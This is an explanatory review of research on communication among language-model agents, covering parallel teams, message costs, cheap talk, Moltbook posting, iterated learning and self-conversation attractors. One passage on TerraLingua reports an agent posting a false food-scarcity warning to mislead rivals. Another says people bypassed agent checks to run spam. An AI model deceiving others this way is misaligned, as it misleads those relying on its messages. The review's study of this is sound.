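Agents working in parallel can finish sooner than agents in a chain, which have to wait for one another. In *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025) calculate how much communication parallel work takes. They divide an input of N items equally among w agents, which are idealised versions of the networks behind language models. They count the messages, the total steps, and the depth, which is the longest series of steps that must follow one another and represents elapsed time.

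One agent can imitate any team by taking each member's turns itself, so a team cannot reduce the total work by more than a constant factor. A team can finish in fewer sequential steps, but never fewer than the total number of steps divided by the number of agents. If a task needs only a fixed number of messages, however long the input is and however many agents share it, a single agent can also solve it in a fixed number of steps. A speed-up that grows with the input therefore requires the number of messages to grow too.

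Three tasks illustrate the possibilities:

- **Looking up a value.** Each agent searches its own part of the input, and the one that finds the value reports it. The number of messages and the depth stay constant. The team can handle a larger input but gains no speed.
- **Deciding whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s.** Each agent works out the answer for its own part, and the agents then combine their answers in pairs. The number of messages grows in proportion to w, and the depth is roughly N/w + log2(w). For 1,024 digits and 32 agents, that is 32 + 5 = 37 steps instead of 1,024, ignoring constant factors.
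- **Following a chain of facts,** as in "Who is the boss of George's friend?" If different agents hold the two facts, nobody can look up the boss until someone has identified the friend. In the worst case, a chain of k facts needs a number of messages and a depth that both grow in proportion to k, and more agents do not speed it up.

The second task takes far more agents if they vote independently than if they exchange messages. If every agent reads the whole string, thinks for about log N steps and then votes, the number of agents needed grows faster than any power of N. If the agents can send messages, N of them are enough at about the same depth.

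These results assume the best possible procedures, but real models make mistakes. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested Llama models with the procedures written out for them. Combining answers in pairs beat voting on odd and even strings, especially long ones. On chains of facts, asking for one fact at a time usually beat voting, but voting sometimes did better on the shortest chains, which had four facts. The researchers suspect that the risk of failing in some round outweighed the advantage of searching fewer facts. For example, if each round succeeded 95% of the time, all four rounds would succeed only 81% of the time.

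### Teams that talk and teams that don't

Whether agents can divide the work or must do it in order also matters in more realistic tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations of model, task and structure, 180 of them on the four benchmarks with full cost records. In independent teams, agents sent their results only to an aggregator, which joined them without checking. Centralised teams worked through an orchestrator, decentralised teams let every agent talk to every other, and hybrid teams combined the two. The researchers gave every structure the same maximum number of iterations in total, so each member of a team had fewer than an agent working alone.

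On financial analysis, where agents could study company filings, news and operations separately, centralised teams scored 0.631 on average, compared with 0.349 for single agents. On a Minecraft crafting task, centralised teams scored 0.282 and single agents 0.568. The teams did worse at crafting because they gave agents unnecessary jobs. In the logs, one agent looked up a recipe that any agent could have found instantly, another checked an inventory that all of them could see, and only a third did necessary work. Independent teams did even worse on crafting, at 0.170. Across all tasks and team structures, using a team changed scores by an average of −0.3%.

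Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4. These figures estimate, from the token logs, the extra computation caused by coordination failures, rather than how much more often the teams failed. The teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Single agents failed about 53% of the time on average, so even a team that always failed would have failed only 1.9 times as often.

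*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) repeats the two figures alongside a theorem about a different quantity. In its model, n agents each do one part of a task and fail with probability p, and a single uncorrected error spoils the result. With four agents and a 5% chance of failure each, the team fails 18.5% of the time, or 4.9% if a central hub catches three-quarters of the errors. The model explains how a checker can help if errors are independent. But in this model, a team can fail at most n times as often as a single agent. Kim and colleagues' teams had at most four agents, so their figure of 17.2 must measure something else.

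The amplification figures also did not significantly predict performance once the researchers accounted for efficiency, overhead and other measures of coordination. They do not isolate the effect of communication either, because the centralised teams exchanged more messages and had an agent that could check the results.

### One word or a sentence

Lorè and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, varied message length more directly. Their agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Before each round, agents sent a sentence, a single word or nothing. The messages did not bind them to any action. The researchers tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

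They measured how stable cooperation was in each condition by plotting the average cooperation rate in each round, drawing a smooth curve through the points and calculating how far the points were from it. This doesn't show how well the agents did, since agents that always defect would count as perfectly stable.

When agents played in pairs, exchanging sentences made play more stable in 20 of 24 combinations of model and scenario, and 17 of these improvements were statistically significant. Single words made play more stable in 16 combinations, 13 of them significantly. The researchers then placed 50 agents in networks with three different patterns of links. In these networks, sentences improved stability or made almost no difference. Single words made play less stable than silence in 7 of 12 combinations of model and network, though only three of these effects were significant. Single words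 also produced two significant improvements, both with Falcon 3.

Lorè and Heydari suggest that single words act as noise in a network because they give readers too little context. Lack of capacity cannot be the whole explanation, since one word can name either of the game's two actions, though it is too short for a condition such as "I'll cooperate if you do". The network experiment also differed from the pair experiment in more than size. Agents sent one message to all their neighbours and chose their actions towards all of them at once, and each model played in only 10 networks, compared with 100 repetitions per scenario for the pairs.

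### How many voices an agent can use

In a larger group, bandwidth also depends on how many messages each agent reads. Huang and Xiao studied this in *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies* (2026), using 7,416 games of Mafia played by copies of Claude Haiku 4.5. A few players are mafia and know who the other mafia are, while the citizens know only their own role. Each day, every player can make a statement of up to 80 words, and then everyone votes to eliminate a player. Each night, the mafia eliminate a citizen. The citizens win if they eliminate all the mafia.

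If m of the n living players are mafia, a random vote eliminates one with probability m/n. Huang and Xiao measure how far the actual probability, q, departs from this with a number θ:

log(q / (1 − q)) = log(m / (n − m)) + θ.

With 5 mafia among 46 players, q is 10.9% when θ is 0 and 18.5% when θ is 0.62. Small differences in q add up over many votes. At this size, simultaneous statements that everyone could read raised θ by 0.62 compared with silence, and citizens won 70% of games instead of 29%. Full communication beat silence in all nine combinations of group size (8 to 46 players) and number of mafia.

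Citizens also did worse when agents spoke one after another than when they spoke simultaneously, with the same word limit, in seven of the nine combinations. Taking turns was better for citizens than silence in only three. Mafia who spoke late could copy what citizens had said. Lopsided votes were about as common under both arrangements, but they targeted mafia 1.08 times as often as chance with turn-taking, compared with 2.53 times with simultaneous statements.

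The researchers limited bandwidth by letting each agent read only a random sample of the day's statements. The table shows how much θ changed compared with silence, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Group | 8 statements a day | 12 statements a day | All statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 players, 5 mafia | +0.23 (−0.16 to +0.61) | +0.39 (−0.14 to +0.88) | +0.80 (+0.30 to +1.29) |
| 70 players, 6 mafia | −0.47 (−0.71 to −0.23) | −0.30 (−0.64 to +0.01) | did not fit in the context |

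With 46 players, reading either eight or twelve statements a day was not clearly better than silence. With 70, reading eight was clearly worse. The difference between group sizes is statistically significant at both limits, though only marginally at twelve statements. Accuracy per vote is also a separate measure from winning. At 70 players, citizens won 18 of 40 games with twelve statements and 16 of 40 in silence.

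Low coverage of large groups does not seem to explain the negative estimate by itself. The estimate is negative with twelve statements from 69 other players but positive with eight from 45, which is about the same share. Crowded contexts do not seem to be the main cause either, because votes in the talking groups were least accurate in the first ten days, when the transcripts were short.

At 100 players, transcript length did become a hard limit. Even at 20 statements a day, a surviving agent filled its 200,000-token context by day 38. Huang and Xiao estimate that an agent reading everything until the end would need about 330,000 tokens. Summaries or a larger context would raise this limit, but the agents had neither.

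The channel's value also depended on what agents chose to say. In their first games with simultaneous statements, 91% of citizens said they were citizens, while only 30% of mafia made the same claim, so silence about one's role was a clue that an agent was mafia. First-day votes picked mafia three times as often as random votes would have. Each agent rewrote its private notes between games and kept them for the next one. By the second or third game, only 21% of citizens announced their role, and the first-day advantage soon almost disappeared. Speaking was dangerous for citizens because the mafia read the same statements. One variant included a detective who could learn other players' roles. In 40 of the 46 cases where the detective revealed itself, the mafia killed it the night after.

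Agents also did not learn to use the channel better over time. When Huang and Xiao gave groups of 16 the notes from sixty games, the groups identified mafia less accurately than groups with no notes. The difference was clear for five of the six sets of notes.

The researchers fixed their hypotheses and decision rules for the tests of bandwidth and group size in advance, but their analysis of the agents' statements was exploratory. Under one lenient rule, they would attribute the failure at 70 players to group size if limited talk raised θ by more than 0.15 at 46 players, even if the confidence interval included zero. They also tested each 70-player setting with only a single line of groups that inherited one another's notes, so the result needs repeating.

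### Why the results differ

Leaving information out helped in Yu and colleagues' household chores but hurt in Mafia, probably because the household agents chose what to omit. A worker that has found an object can report its location, which the next worker needs, and drop the rest. In Mafia, the software dropped whole statements at random, and there was no way to tell beforehand which ones would expose a liar. Letting agents summarise all the statements within a token limit might do less damage than giving them a random sample of the same length.

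The two cases in which a little talk was worse than none both involved large groups of fairly small models. In both, silent agents could still use past moves or votes as evidence. A vague message may distract agents from that evidence, though neither experiment tested this. Further experiments could test whether a stronger model ignores a useless word, or whether the same models recover when they can ask what it meant.

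The opportunity to ask might also explain a smaller disagreement between two studies of office work. Yu and colleagues' teams of agents did worse than a single agent with the full context in all three comparisons, while Kim and colleagues' decentralised teams scored 0.664 on the same benchmark against 0.629 for single agents. Yu's agents passed information one way through a relay, so an email address that the first agent left out was hard to recover. Kim's agents exchanged messages over several rounds and could supply what was missing. But the studies also used different models and selections of tasks, and a gap of 0.035 is small with 50 to 100 tasks per configuration.

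## What changes when messages cost something or disappear?

Penalizing agents for each symbol mainly affects how long their messages are, while penalizing them for each message affects how often they speak. Delay and expiry may not penalize the sender, but they make a message less useful to its readers.

### A price on every symbol

*Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) found that networks with no penalty on message length gave their longest messages to the most frequent inputs. A speaker named 1,000 inputs for a listener, using up to 30 symbols per message. The inputs varied in frequency much as words do, with the most common appearing 13% of the time and the rarest a thousandth as often.

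The networks' messages averaged 29.40 symbols, weighted by how often each input occurred, while the most efficient code would average 2.29. English words average 3.68 characters when weighted the same way. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, including one that ends the message, the most efficient code uses one symbol for the most common input, two for each of the next 39 and three for each of the other 960.

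Long messages were easier for the listener to tell apart even before training, while untrained speakers wrote no longer than chance would predict. To offset the listener's bias, the researchers added a price to the speaker's training objective:

loss = communication error + α × message length

At α = 0.5, the average message length fell to 7.22 and the most common inputs received the shortest ones. Training also became slower and failed more often as α rose. In a version with 1,000 symbols, α = 1 produced a nearly optimal code, but at higher values the agents never learned to communicate.

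Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020), in *LazImpa*, looked for the wasted symbols by replacing them one at a time and checking whether the listener's answer changed. Only about 3.3 symbols per message mattered, and they were at the end. The team then introduced a price that rose with the agents' accuracy:

α = accuracy^45 / 10

The penalty per symbol was only 0.0009 at 90% accuracy and 0.064 at 99%, so the agents could experiment with long messages before the penalty became large. This penalty alone did not shorten the messages. The useful symbols came last, so the pressure to be brief reduced accuracy, which in turn removed the penalty.

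Penalising message length worked once the researchers also made the listener "impatient", meaning that it guesses after every symbol. Training counts the errors in all these guesses, so the speaker does better by putting useful symbols first, and it can then drop the rest. The weighted average length fell to 3.78 symbols, close to the 3.55 characters of four human languages. With an impatient listener but no length penalty, common inputs got shorter messages than rare ones, but overall length stayed at around 20 symbols.

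Rita and colleagues conclude that efficient codes need both a penalty on message length and an impatient listener. Yet Chaabouni and colleagues had shortened messages with a length penalty alone. Their penalty of 0.5 was five times the highest that Rita's formula allows, and it did not drop when accuracy did. A large, fixed penalty can apparently shorten messages without an impatient listener, but more runs end without a working code.

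### Late messages

An impatient listener guesses after every symbol, so it is in effect penalized for delay, because a fact in the twentieth symbol comes too late to help the first nineteen guesses. Delay also does harm outside training, because the world can change before a message is read. If a road has a 10% chance each hour of switching between open and closed, a report that takes five hours to reach its reader has a 59% chance of arriving before the road has switched at all. A map of the same roads would lose almost no accuracy in that time.

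Delay also slows copying. In the earlier example, new copies doubled each round, so with one-hour rounds the number reaches 1,024 after ten hours. If the software holds every post for an extra hour, only five rounds fit into ten hours, and the fifth produces 32 copies. Delay gives people time to respond, but it does not stop the spread, because each post still leads to two more. Expiry can stop it by removing posts before enough agents have read them. Both settings hinder corrections as much as errors.

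### Deciding whether to speak

When each message has a price, an agent needs a way to stay silent. Researchers can add a gate, an extra output that gives the probability of sending anything at this step, and train it by reinforcement learning. The agent pays the price whenever it sends. A well-trained gate opens when

chance that the message improves the receiver's action × value of the improvement > price.

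Suppose a delivery agent takes the main road unless a partner warns it. The road is blocked one day in ten, and a wrong choice adds 20 minutes to the trip. If each message carries a penalty equal to one minute of delay, the partner should write only on blocked days. The agent still knows whether the road is clear, because silence means that it is. If the penalty is 25 minutes, the partner should never write, and the agent loses an average of two minutes a day.

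Penalizing messages makes it even harder for agents to develop a code from scratch, because early messages incur the penalty without bringing any benefit, so the sender learns to stay silent. Applying the penalty only once the code works, as Rita and colleagues did with message length, should avoid this. The division of benefits also matters, because a sender that bears the full penalty but receives half the gain will withhold some messages whose benefit to the team exceeds the penalty.

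Under a quota, an agent with one message left has to consider whether something more important will happen later, and it may finish the task without using that message. An agent charged a price for each message can pay again to send another. If the agent is a language model with fixed weights, a quota or price can change its decision to speak only if the agent can see it in its context or the software enforces it.

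### Free messages between agents with different goals

So far the agents have wanted the same outcome. When their goals differ, a receiver also has to judge whether a message is true. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free, non-binding and impossible to verify. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of it in 1982.

Imagine an agent that asks a scheduler for computing time. Its true need, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the agent knows it. The scheduler grants an amount a and wants it to equal θ. The agent wants a little more, θ + b:

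scheduler's loss = (a − θ)²

agent's loss = (a − θ − b)²

If the scheduler believed exact requests, the agent would always overstate its need by b. The scheduler would learn to subtract b, the agent would add more, and exact numbers would lose their meaning. Vague messages can survive. Suppose the agent reports only which of several intervals contains θ, and the scheduler grants the middle of that interval. At a boundary between two intervals, the agent must be indifferent between the two grants, otherwise it would misreport needs close to that boundary. This requires each interval to be 4b longer than the one below it. For N intervals to fit between 0 and 1,

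2N(N − 1)b < 1.

At b = 0.05, at most three intervals fit. Their lengths are 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15, so the cuts are at 2/15 and 7/15. An agent whose need is exactly 2/15 would like a grant of 0.183, which is halfway between the two nearest grants, 0.067 and 0.3.

The three possible messages carry about 1.4 bits on average. A larger channel could not carry more about θ, because the limit comes from the conflict, not the capacity. The messages still reduce the scheduler's expected loss from 0.083 to 0.016. Once b reaches 0.25, free messages convey nothing. Messages can also be useless at any b if the scheduler ignores them and the agent therefore has no reason to make them informative.

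### When paying makes a claim believable

A cost can make a claim credible if it deters those for whom the claim is false. Michael Spence set out this idea in 1973 using the example of job applicants, who find a degree easier to earn if they are more able. Suppose agents can request priority, which is worth 10 to an agent with an urgent job and 3 to any other. If requests are free, every agent makes one, and the scheduler can't use them to identify urgent jobs. With a fee of 5, only agents with urgent jobs ask, whereas a fee of 2 deters nobody and a fee of 12 deters everyone.

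The fee works because urgent agents value priority more than other agents do. If priority were worth 10 to every agent, no single fee could separate the urgent ones from the rest. The scheduler could then ask for something harder for a dishonest agent to produce, such as a log of completed work that costs 4 to supply if the work exists and 15 to fake.

A flat fee does not help with the request for computing time, since it adds the same amount to every request and leaves the agent's preference for a larger one unchanged. A charge that rises with the amount requested does help. If the agent pays 2b per unit, asking for r when it needs θ gives a total loss of

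(r − θ − b)² + 2br,

which is smallest at r = θ. At b = 0.05, a charge of 0.1 per unit makes exact honesty the agent's best choice.

The charge needed for that precision averages 0.05 and raises the agent's expected loss from 0.018 to 0.053, an increase larger than the scheduler's gain. The agent and scheduler are better off in total only if the payment is put to some use. The software also has to read each request to set the charge, so the charge depends on content and is no longer a property of the channel alone. A charge per symbol would have the same effect only if larger requests needed longer messages.

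### Writing that outlives its author

In *TerraLingua* (Paolo, Warner and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents can send both short-lived and lasting messages. Twenty agents start with 50 units of energy each on a grid of 50 by 50 cells. They lose one unit per step, regain energy by finding food, can reproduce, and die after at most 100 steps. At each step, an agent can broadcast a free message to any others in sight, who receive it at the next step. It can also use its turn to leave an artefact, a text of up to 500 tokens that stays in its cell for as long as the author chooses. Anyone who enters the cell can read, edit or destroy the artefact.

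Some artefacts led to a long series of others. In one run, notes about first meetings led to project ideas, then a protocol for sharing energy and finally a master plan. In another, an agent left markers to find its own way, and others later used them to reach food. In a third sequence, an agent left an artefact at step 2,603 ordering all agents to report to one cell. Several manifestos against such orders followed, the last at step 2,707, when the agent that wrote the first order must already have been dead.

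The researchers varied one feature at a time, except in the plentiful-food condition, which also gave agents a longer history. They ran each condition five times, for up to 3,000 steps, and the table gives averages. A lineage is a series of artefacts in which each draws on an earlier one.

| Condition | Steps survived | Artefacts per agent | Longest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.31 | 175 |
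| Artefacts invisible once written | 2,251 | 3.29 | 51 |
| Agents see 20 past steps instead of one | 755 | 2.84 | 200 |
| No encouragement to explore | 1,590 | 2.33 | 152 |
| Plentiful food and 20 past steps | 419 | 3.70 | 102 |

When agents could not see artefacts, lineages were less than a third as long. Their groups also had the least division of labour and collective memory, and agents took energy from each other far more often. Visible artefacts therefore seem to help agents build on earlier work. However, the populations that could not see artefacts lasted longest, and Paolo and colleagues suggest that this was because their agents had less to process.

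Lineages of 51 are surprising when nobody can read an artefact. A language model identified the lineages by judging what had influenced each author, including the author's memory and observations, so some links may have come from conversation and others may be mistakes. The same doubt applies to part of the 175 in the standard condition. Conversation clearly passed on something, because groups without visible artefacts had the most cultural norms per community. The researchers infer that these norms were short-lived, but the number of norms doesn't show how long each one lasted.

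They also argue that culture grows when memory is stored in the world rather than in a longer context for each agent. The populations with a longer history did die sooner, but their longest lineages were longer than in the standard condition. The earlier deaths may only reflect how badly the 32-billion-parameter model, from 2025, handled long prompts. None of the conditions set how long artefacts lasted, so the experiment compares readable writing with unreadable writing but doesn't compare short expiry with long. Fixing the lifespan at 10, 100 or 1,000 steps would test this directly.

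In one condition, writing an artefact used 10 units of energy, as much as an agent needed to live for ten steps. The share of highly novel artefacts rose from 0.21% to 0.98%, as would be expected if agents stopped spending energy on repeating themselves. But the artefacts were less complex, and the researchers count this use of energy among the causes of early extinction. Artefacts are also more likely to be novel in a short run, because there are fewer earlier ones to resemble. The result would be clearer if writing carried a penalty that didn't threaten the agent's survival.

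Writing a message used no energy, whether it was true or false, which also left room for deception, though this was rare. One agent posted a warning that food was scarce in the south. In its recorded reasoning, the agent wrote that it wanted to mislead others and have a clear path. Other agents left farewells. Cognizant's *What Happens When AI Agents Build Societies* (2026) quotes one: "Final breath: The journey was short. Farewell." Language models are trained on many human farewells, so these notes are weak evidence that lasting artefacts make agents want to be remembered.

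### What nearly free posting produced

Posting on Moltbook, the public message board for AI agents, cost an agent almost nothing because its operator paid for the tokens and the site at first had no rate limits. One account made 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes, according to *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026).

Much of what appeared on the site was repetitive or went unanswered. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) summarises an early analysis by Lin and colleagues, which found that about a third of messages were copies of viral templates and that over 93% of comments received no reply. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) cautions that agents can look like a society when many of them react to the same prominent posts without engaging with one another. This fits Li's finding that 93.8% of comments responded directly to a post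 rather than to another comment. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), which covers the longer period from the site's opening to the end of July, still found that most exchanges were one-way and that mutual exchanges were far more common on Reddit.

Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, separates two reasons why a comment might go unanswered within an hour:

share answered within an hour = share ever answered × share of those answers that arrive within an hour

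In Moltbook's first week, most comments never got a direct reply, but the replies that came usually arrived within seconds. Faster agents would therefore barely lengthen conversations. If 7% of comments get a reply and each reply has the same chance of getting another, only about 0.5% of comments lead to a reply that itself gets a reply. Showing agents older comments again would do more to lengthen conversations. Eziz notes that the site's ranking, its moderation or the scheduling of agents could also explain the pattern.

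The posts remained on the site, but *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* reports that growth in a post's comments fell roughly in inverse proportion to its age, much as on Twitter. Threads also drifted from the original post. Li estimates that the post's characteristics faded by half within 0.58 levels of reply when a person had apparently prompted it, and within 0.72 when the agent had apparently acted alone. That leaves about 30% and 38% after one full level. These measurements cover single posts and threads, so a topic could last longer if agents kept starting new posts about it.

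How long a message matters depends on both how long the software stores it and whether agents encounter it again. Li found that 85.9% of first contacts between agents came through newly published posts. In *TerraLingua*, artefacts stayed in place in a world that agents walked through, so agents could come across them generations later.

Free posting may itself have reduced the number of replies. If each agent reads 20 posts for every one it writes, a post has 20 readers on average. If each agent still reads 20 but writes ten, a post has two. At a 10% chance of copying, the expected number of new copies per post then falls from 2 to 0.2, so heavy posting can keep most posts from spreading while a prominent few still do. But nobody ran a second Moltbook that charged for posts, so there is no direct comparison. Reddit is also free to post on and has longer conversations, which suggests that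 free posting isn't the only cause.

### How far people steered the posts

Moltbook is hard to accept as a society without people in the loop, though *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats it as one. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how operators write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and how people bypassed the checks on agents to run spam campaigns. Such files can also determine how readily an agent speaks. For example, one set of rules in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes the advice "better to engage than stay silent". Security flaws also let people post directly as any agent.

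Li tried to measure human influence from timing. Agents on the software most used with Moltbook wake at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so Li reasoned that irregular posts suggest a person's prompting. The measure is

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap.

Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classes 15.3% as autonomous because their coefficient of variation was below 0.5, and 54.8% as human-influenced because theirs was above 1. Of six phenomena that attracted wide attention, including a religion and manifestos against humanity, none clearly began with an autonomous agent.

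The percentages are less certain than the general finding. If an agent wakes every four hours and decides for itself whether to post, with the same probability q each time, its CoV is √(1 − q). An agent that posts at a quarter of its wake-ups would score 0.87 and count as ambiguous. To count as autonomous, it would have to post at more than three-quarters of them. A 44-hour shutdown could also distort the scores. If the calculation includes that gap, an agent that otherwise posted exactly every four hours for the whole fortnight would score just above 1 and count as human-influenced.

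Li uses the shutdown as a check on the method. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours after the site reopened, compared with 36.9% overall. But a person had to log each agent back in, so agents with attentive operators would return first whether or not those operators dictated the posts.

Four accounts produced 32% of all comments in Li's data, with less than a second between their coordinated actions. After the site intervened, their share of activity fell from 32.1% to 0.5%. A limit on each account would be easier to evade than a price on each post, because one person can run many accounts. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, an average of 88 each. With a cap of ten posts a day per account, the average operator could still publish 880 a day. With a price on each post, that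 operator would pay for all 880, however many accounts they used.

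## Which patterns survive being passed on, and what does diversity change?

Agents rarely copy a message exactly when they pass it on, and instead write their own version. If their changes go in no particular direction, the content gradually becomes less distinct. If they all make the same small change, the changes add up, and after enough steps the content depends more on the agents than on what the first one wrote.

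### Learning from the last learner

Linguists study this process as iterated learning, a model Simon Kirby introduced in 2001. The first learner hears some utterances, infers a language from them and produces new utterances. The second learner hears only those new utterances. Kirby and others used the model to explain why human languages are compositional. As in the game with sixteen coloured shapes, a regular language takes fewer examples to learn than a list of arbitrary names, so a learner who hears only a sample can pick up more of it.

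Ease of learning alone would favour a language with one word for everything, which would be the easiest to learn but useless. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (Rita, Strub and colleagues, 2022) describes later work by Kirby and colleagues, who found that structured languages emerge as a compromise between being easy to learn and being informative. Both properties appear in *Searching for Structure* (2024), where language models learned artificial words for objects that differ in shape, colour and number. One of the languages marks number with a regular ending, "pepi" for two objects and "pitite" for three. But "ginupepi" means two objects of the second shape in any of the three colours, so a listener cannot tell which colour the speaker saw.

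### Where a chain of learners ends up

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain leads if the learners update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Suppose there are two hypotheses, A and B. Before it receives any evidence, every agent gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, which is its prior. An agent that holds A sends a 1 and an agent that holds B sends a 0, but noise flips one message in ten. The next agent calculates

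P(A | message) = P(message | A) × P(A) / P(message).

The probability of A is 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.03) = 0.95 after a 1 and 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27) = 0.21 after a 0. The agent then samples from its beliefs, adopting A with that probability, and sends a message accordingly.

If the previous agent held A, the next one therefore holds A with a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.21 = 0.88. If the previous agent held B, the figure is 0.28. So if p is the probability that the current agent holds A,

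next p = 0.28 + 0.60 × p.

Only p = 0.7 stays the same from step to step, and each step multiplies the distance from 0.7 by 0.60. A chain that starts with an agent certain of B reaches 0.28 after one step, 0.65 after five and 0.70 after ten. By then the first message has almost no influence, and the chain reproduces the prior that all the agents share.

With 40% noise the chain also ends at 0.7, but the factor is 0.03, so a single step almost erases the first agent's belief. A wider channel slows this loss. If each agent sends three separate bits with 10% noise, the factor is 0.89, and the gap takes 20 steps to fall below a tenth of its original size, compared with 5 steps for a single bit. For these learners, bandwidth and noise affect how fast the original message fades but not what replaces it. Griffiths and Kalish prove this for any number of hypotheses and any amount of data, as long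 as all agents have the same prior and the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other. If messages are noiseless and always distinguish the hypotheses, the chain can't move between them, and the first agent's hypothesis survives forever.

Many learners do not sample. They pick whichever hypothesis is likeliest, and the channel then affects where the chain ends:

| Noise | Samplers end at | Gap shrinks by a factor of | Agents that pick the likeliest end at |
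|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 0.70 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

At 10% noise, a message outweighs the prior, so each agent adopts whatever the message indicates. Noise flips the chain equally often in both directions, and A and B end up equally common. At 40% noise, the prior in favour of A outweighs the message, and every agent picks A. Agents switch from following the message to following the prior at 30% noise, where the two balance.

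Agents that pick the most likely hypothesis can also magnify a slight preference. Suppose half of all messages fit A and B equally well and the other half have 10% noise. An agent that receives an uninformative message falls back on its prior and picks A. For any prior on A between 0.5 and 0.9, agents in the chain would end up holding A 92% of the time, even if they favoured it by only 51 to 49.

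All these chains stop reflecting the facts because every agent after the first relies only on the message it inherits. Suppose instead that B is true and that every agent also makes its own observation, which is wrong one time in ten. If the agents sample and treat the inherited message as a second, equally reliable observation, the probability that an agent holds A settles at 0.32 instead of 0.70. If they ignored the message, it would be 0.28. The message makes agents slightly less accurate here because it partly reflects the prior, which they then count twice.

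### The telephone game

Language models have no stated priors, and it isn't clear that they have priors in this sense at all. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) measured the texts instead. They gave a model a text written by a person and asked it to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it for a new one, or continue it. They then gave the output to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and continued for 50 steps. They ran five chains for each combination of six models, 20 starting texts and three instructions, or 1,800 chains in total.

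At each step they measured length, reading difficulty, positivity and toxicity, which is a classifier's estimate of how likely a text is to be rude or disrespectful. For each property they fitted a line,

value after 50 steps = I + s × starting value,

and calculated the value that would no longer change, I / (1 − s), which they call the attractor. Its strength is 1 − s when s lies between 0 and 1. If I is 0.4 and s is 0.2, for example, the attractor is at 0.5 and has a strength of 0.8. A text that starts at 0 ends at 0.4 and one that starts at 1 ends at 0.6. The slope s does the same job as the factor of 0.60 in the chain of Bayesian learners, but over 50 steps instead of one.

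Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition, but any slope between −1 and 1 qualifies, so the differences in strength are more informative. Attractors were strongest when the models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased one, with a difference of 0.22 to 0.42 (95% credible interval). One starting text was a furious message breaking off a friendship. It still broke off the friendship after 50 rounds of rephrasing by GPT-3.5, but after 50 continuations it had become a eulogy for a dear friend.

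Attraction may be stronger for continuing a text partly because the model outputs only the continuation, so no agent after the first sees the original. But Perez and colleagues also asked Llama-3-8B for new texts with changes that ranged from "very minor" to "radical", and attraction again grew with the freedom allowed, except for length. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, strengthened attraction for rephrasing and taking inspiration but not for continuing. This resembles the effect of noise on samplers, though the researchers interpret it as randomness loosening the constraints of a tight instruction, which has little effect when the instruction is already open.

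Tests of single replies can miss this drift. On one starting text, Mistral-7B's first version was less toxic than Llama3-8B's, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's version was much less toxic than Mistral-7B's. Chains could also break down suddenly. One Mistral chain continuing a text about a board game went from 12 hashtags to 283 in a single step, and by step 45 it was almost entirely hashtags with short descriptions. The six models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer models may have different attractors.

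### Two copies in conversation

When two copies of one model talk to each other, each reply becomes part of what both copies read. In May 2025, Anthropic described an example in the system card released with Claude Opus 4. Two instances in open conversation drifted towards discussing the nature of consciousness, then towards mutual gratitude and spiritual themes, and often ended in emoji and declared silence. Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?* quotes the card, which calls this a "remarkably strong and unexpected attractor state" that emerged without intentional training. In some conversations, the instances discussed philosophy and thanked each other but brought the exchange to a natural end before the spiritual stage.

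*‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, a forum post, reports that about 100% of open-ended conversations between copies of Claude 4 reach this state. Anthropic found that about 13% of interactions reached it within 50 turns when the instances had specific tasks or roles, including harmful ones. The difference fits Perez and colleagues' finding that a tight instruction weakens attraction, but a task that brought in other material at each turn would also weaken it.

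Anthropic later compared several of its models in the same way. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, each model had 200 conversations of 30 turns, started with variously worded invitations to act freely. The most common topics differed:

| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | about 72% |
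| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | about 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity | about 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | about 50% |

The 35% figure for Opus 4 is far below the earlier figure of about 100%, probably because the two measure different things. A conversation can reach spiritual themes near its end and still have another main topic, and the later test also varied the wording of the invitation. In the table, even models from one developer settled on different subjects, so consciousness is unlikely to be the default topic for any two language models with nothing else to do.

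It is still unclear why Opus 4 in particular drifted this way. *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the drift to an image model repeatedly copying its own output until the pictures become caricatures. A preference too small to notice in one reply could be enough to cause the drift. If each reply were 5% more effusive than the message it answered, thirty replies would multiply the effusiveness by 4.3. A person usually interrupts this process by changing the subject or asking for something, whereas a copy of the same model has the same preference and adds to the drift.

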